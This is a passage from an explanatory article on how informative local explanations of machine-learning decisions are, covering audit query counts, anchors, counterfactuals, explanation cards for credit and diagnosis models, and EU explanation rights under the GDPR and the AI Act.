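The formula works because the output of a function with a limited slope cannot change at only a single point. If the output differs by ε at some value, it still differs at every value less than ε/L away. These values form an interval of length 2ε/L. With L = 1, a feature change of 5% and an output change of 1%, each query has a 40% chance of landing in that interval, and five queries find the change with probability 1 − 0.6^5, about 92%.

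This is too optimistic if the change happens at the edge of the range. Suppose the output stays flat until the feature has risen by 4% and then climbs by 1% over the last stretch. The change is visible in only a fifth of the range, so five queries find it 67% of the time, and the auditor needs 11 to exceed 90%. The published proof overlooks this case. Evenly spaced queries avoid the problem. If the auditor queries one sixth, one half and five sixths of the way along the range, every value lies within 0.0084 of a query, so a change of 0.01 anywhere must show up in at least one of the three outputs.

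The number of queries needed grows quickly if several features may change together. With p features, and distance measured by the largest change in any of them, the chance that a query reveals the change becomes (2ε/(Lδ))^p. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Their formula gives 88% for that number and reaches 90% at about 22,000. They also prove a lower limit on the number of queries that holds for every way of choosing them, even if each query also returns the gradient. In this example, one can divide the range into 2^p cubes, each large enough to hide a peak of height ε. An auditor who visits only a few of the cubes will usually miss the peak.

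The table applies these results to the same values of L, δ and ε. The figures for random queries and the lower limit correspond to 90% sensitivity with no false alarms, while the grid finds every such change.

| Features changing together | Random queries, by the formula | Random queries, change in a corner of the range | Evenly spaced grid | Fewest possible for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
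| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million | 59,000 | 922 |
| 20 | 210 million | 220 trillion | 3.5 billion | 940,000 |

An auditor who tests features one at a time needs only 60 queries for 20 features, but would miss a model that reacts to a watermark only when all the watermark's pixels change together.

The auditor also has to know L. If L is 100, the grid for one feature takes about 250 queries, and the grid for ten takes about 10^24. If the auditor assumes too small a value for L, the test still raises no false alarms, but it can miss a narrow peak. When nobody knows L, a clean result rules out only changes wider than the gaps between the queries. Bilodeau and colleagues point to methods that need fewer queries, such as learning which parts of an image to blur, but nobody has proved which questions these methods work for.

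### Explanations that cover a region

Each query reveals the output at a single input. If the receiver must allow for every continuous function, no finite set of outputs is informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, because randomly sampled inputs will almost surely include none of those the auditor tried. Some explanations remain informative even for very rich function classes, and each makes a statement about a region that contains a positive share of the data.

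A perfect anchor is one example. Take decision trees of any depth with outputs between −1 and 1, where the sign of the output determines the label. The Rademacher complexity is still 1 after the receiver learns the prediction for x0. The receiver then learns that everyone in a certain box, which contains a share c of the data, has the same label as x0. If a sample point falls in the box and the coin toss gives it the opposite label, no remaining tree can fit it, and the best possible output is close to 0. This happens to c/2 of the sample on average, so the complexity falls to 1 − c/2. An anchor that covers 20% of the data lowers it to 0.9, and one that covers a millionth of the data hardly changes it.

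An anchor with a precision of 99% leaves the complexity at 1, because a deep tree can put a tiny leaf around each sample point in the box, give it whatever label the coin toss requires, and place the other exceptions so that the total is still exactly 1%. The definition is stricter here than most auditors need. The anchor is still useful to someone who draws one applicant at random from the box, since they can predict that person's decision with 99% confidence. The 459 clean queries from the box test support a precision of at least 99%, but no number of random queries can prove that a continuous box has no exceptions.

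Strong counterfactuals are informative for a similar reason: everyone closer to x0 than the counterfactual must have x0's label. The refused applicant's strong counterfactual is about 0.6 away, so neither earning 500 euros more nor owing 5,000 euros less would have been enough on its own. However, practical search algorithms return only weak counterfactuals.

Gradients become informative if the provider also gives a radius r and a number δ, and guarantees that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within distance r of x0. Günther and colleagues call such explanations *locally stable*. They prove the result for differentiable functions whose slopes have an upper limit. That limit keeps the complexity finite, as would restricting the outputs to between −1 and 1.

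For the bank's rule, income − 4 × debt + income × debt, the guarantee holds with δ = 1 at any radius. Suppose the applicant considers reapplying with an income of 2,500 euros and a debt of 17,000. The gradient predicts a score of −2 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, which would mean a loan. The guarantee limits the error to δ/2 times the squared distance, here 0.17, so the score could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.27. Since that range includes both refusals and loans, the applicant can tell that the gradient's prediction doesn't settle the outcome. The actual score is −0.05, a refusal.

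### Proving that a region is safe

Proving a perfect anchor for a decision tree takes no extra work. Each leaf corresponds to a box in which all inputs get the same output, and anyone who has the tree can read the sides of the box from the tests on the path to that leaf.

For other models, one can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Take applicants who earn between 2,000 and 2,200 euros and owe between 19,000 and 20,000. Then income lies between 2 and 2.2, −4 × debt between −8 and −7.6, and income × debt between 3.8 and 4.4. Adding these ranges puts the score between −2.2 and −1, which proves that the bank refuses every such applicant. No number of random queries could prove this.

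On larger boxes, the method can give bounds that are too loose. The bank also refuses everyone with an income of at most 2,500 and a debt of at least 18,000, but for debts up to 50,000 the same calculation gives an upper bound of 7.8 on the score. This bound is too high because the calculation uses the lowest debt in one term and the highest in another, although each applicant has only one debt. Dividing the debt range into seven strips and repeating the calculation on each proves the anchor. If ten features each needed seven strips, there would be about 280 million boxes to check.

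In a neural network, this overshoot can build up from layer to layer. It is NP-hard to decide exactly whether a ReLU network gives the other label to any input in a box. A Lipschitz bound gives a faster proof that the label stays the same within some distance of an input, but for the accurate transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained, the bound was so large that this distance would be close to zero.

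Locally stable gradients are in one sense easier to certify for ReLU networks. Anyone with the weights can calculate the distance from x0 to the nearest boundary of its linear region, and the gradient is constant within that distance. But the distance tends to shrink as networks grow, so certificates for large networks may be correct but cover almost nobody.

### A card for a refused loan

In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose that providers send an *explanation card* with each explanation. On the card, the provider states in plain language where the explanation holds and which conclusions the reader may draw from it.

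Günther and colleagues first consider a loan refused by a decision tree trained on German credit data. The bank tells an applicant without savings that a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks would lead to a loan. They expect the applicant to assume that saving more can't hurt, that the advice will still hold when the applicant is a little older, and that similar people get similar advice. None of this follows from the counterfactual itself.

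The card adds the missing information:

- The advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might.
- The bank refuses similar applicants under 26.5 for the same reason and gives them the same advice.

Günther and colleagues find where the advice holds by taking the leaf of the tree that contains the counterfactual, because everyone in that leaf gets a loan. They find who else can use the advice by looking for people in the applicant's own leaf who would land in the counterfactual's leaf if they made the same change. Both regions are boxes, and the guarantees are exact.

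Günther and colleagues prove that these regions make the explanation informative even if the receiver must allow for every continuous function. A guarantee that more savings never hurt an applicant's chances would not be enough by itself, because it covers only a line through the space of applicants, and a random sample almost never includes a point on it.

A card can also expose odd behaviour that a counterfactual alone would not show. In another example, a tree of depth 10 trained on Californian census data predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The suggested counterfactual is a master's degree and 32 hours of work. According to the card, this holds only if the person's education does not exceed a master's degree, so a doctorate could undo the benefit.

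The guarantees on both cards come from single decision trees. A random forest averages many trees, and the box around a counterfactual for which a guarantee is easily proven must fit inside one leaf of every tree, so it tends to shrink as the forest grows. Günther and colleagues train a forest of 20 trees on the census data, but they use it to illustrate a decision boundary for which the intuitive reading of a counterfactual fails. The cards also don't cover retraining, so an applicant who needs two years to save the money may face a different model by then.

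A dishonest bank could invent the regions, but an invented region, unlike a list of SHAP values, can conflict with other people's decisions. If a 25-year-old without savings or a checking account gets a loan, the card is false. To check small regions, an auditor who relies on real applicants still needs the very large samples that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated.

### A card for a diagnosis

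The second card is for a doctor who wants to understand why a model classifies a patient as having heart disease. The model consists of 100 boosted trees of depth 3, and its explanation is a set of SHAP values. Günther and colleagues expect doctors to plot the SHAP values for age against age for many patients, see them rise, and conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. In one of their examples, the plot rises, but the patient's predicted risk falls when only age increases. Changing age also changes the SHAP values of other features, possibly including chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show these changes.

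For each feature, the card plots the SHAP values of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. Varying each neighbour's age while keeping everything else fixed produces 50 curves showing how the prediction changes. Each curve is shifted to pass through that neighbour's SHAP value, and two dotted lines on the card mark the highest and lowest of the curves. The SHAP plot is a fair guide to how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but the doctor should not read it that way if they are far apart.

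The region is larger than the word "local" might suggest. On the full card, it includes men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. Only the 50 neighbours' curves are guaranteed to stay within the dotted lines. If another patient in the region resembles these neighbours as much as they resemble each other, the chance that this patient's curve falls outside the lines at a given age is at most 2 in 51, or about 4%. The chance that it falls outside at one or more ages can be higher.

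Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative if they stay nearly constant throughout a region. Because SHAP is complete, if each SHAP value changes by no more than its own tolerance, the output changes by no more than the sum of the tolerances. For outputs between 0 and 1, the explanation is informative if this sum is smaller than f(x0) or smaller than 1 − f(x0).

An explanation can be informative in this sense and still allow a wide range of scores. Suppose a patient's score is 0.7 and each of five features has a tolerance of 0.1. Other patients in the region can then have any score from 0.2 to 1. The proof also does not use the way SHAP divides credit between features. The same proof would work if the provider said only that the score stays within 0.5 of the patient's throughout the region. The card does not establish the theorem's condition, which must hold at every point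 in the region, not just 50 of them.

The most useful part of the card is the pair of dotted lines, which come from running the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying. The lines are there to check the SHAP values.

For a random forest with 100 trees of unlimited depth, the gap between the lines was so large that readers can learn from the card only that they should not trust the plot. Günther and colleagues consider such warnings part of a card's purpose. All their examples use tree-based models. They leave user studies to future work, so it remains unknown whether applicants and doctors who receive cards draw better conclusions.

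### Weights, training data and readable models

An auditor with a copy of the model can run it without the bank's knowledge, so the bank cannot recognise test applications and treat them differently. With the weights of a neural network, the auditor can also calculate the exact slopes for all features in one pass, without a separate query for each feature. The auditor also needs the weights to prove statements about whole regions by calculating with ranges.

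Access to a model's internals can reveal behaviour that random queries would probably miss. Suppose a bank's decision tree refuses everyone whose income is between 2,431 and 2,432 euros. An auditor who draws incomes evenly from 0 to 4,000 needs about 12,000 queries for a 95% chance of hitting that interval. Someone who can read the tree sees the two thresholds immediately. In a neural network, the same rule could be spread over many weights, none of which means much by itself. Access to the weights makes more tests possible, but the auditor still has to know what to test for.

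An auditor with the training data can check which inputs are realistic and whether district is a close substitute for nationality among the bank's customers. With the training code as well, the auditor can retrain the model with other random seeds and count how many applicants would get a different main reason for their refusal. But the data do not determine what the model learned, since equally accurate models can rely on different features.

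A bank could also use a model that people can read. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so the bank can print the whole rule on a page. For an additive model, it can publish one curve per feature. Anyone who has the curves can calculate every score, so the theorems about local explanations no longer matter. Publishing the curves is much better than sending each applicant their SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove that a single SHAP explanation is uninformative even for additive models, if the curves may have arbitrarily many steps.

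In 2019, Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The loss in accuracy depends on the task. In Enouen and Liu's experiments, an additive model with a few interactions could match a neural network on bike rentals, but a purely additive model did far worse than a neural network on bird photographs. Interpretable models are therefore a realistic option for many credit decisions, but not for tasks like recognising images or writing text. A bank may object that publishing its rule would reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system.

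The bank could promise that its model is simple without publishing it. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are uninformative unless the developer asserts either that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. The promise helps only if the applicant has reason to believe it.

### What the law requires

European law gives refused applicants two rights to an explanation. The older one, under the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018 and covers decisions made solely by automated means. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in a case involving the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check.

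The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but telling the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result may be. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

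The court's requirement fits direct queries much better than attributions. "With a debt of 5,000 euros you would have received the loan" describes how different data would have changed the result, whereas "income −2.5, debt −1.5" does not. The word "actually" also excludes explanations of some other rule that happens to give the same decision. But the court did not require companies to say how large a region their statement covers, so a weak counterfactual might satisfy the ruling and still be uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition.

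The newer right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, applies when a company or authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes credit assessment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data-protection rule, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human played a real part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

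When applicants can start using Article 86 is less clear. The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the main duties for Annex III systems, including credit assessment systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule concerns sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the general application date as unchanged. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 its credit model does not legally count as high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86 against it.

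From 2 December 2027, Article 13 will also require providers of Annex III systems to make those systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The requirement will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. In 2025, Günther and colleagues found it "hard to imagine" that current local explanations could be appropriate for high-risk uses under the Act. In their 2026 paper, they argue that explanation cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and give a bank information to use in its answers under Article 86. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that most providers will follow. If those standards do not require providers to state the region in which an explanation is valid, a provider might comply while giving explanations that are uninformative for a complex model.

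In the United States, developers of the most advanced AI models have agreed to outside audits or will face them under state law. Whether local explanations matter depends on what the auditors have to check. To check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, an auditor needs records, test results and interviews with staff, and a score for each word of a prompt would add little. Local explanations become relevant if the auditor wants to know why a model took a particular harmful action. Even then, an auditor with access to the model can test a suspected cause directly by removing or changing parts of the input and running the model again.
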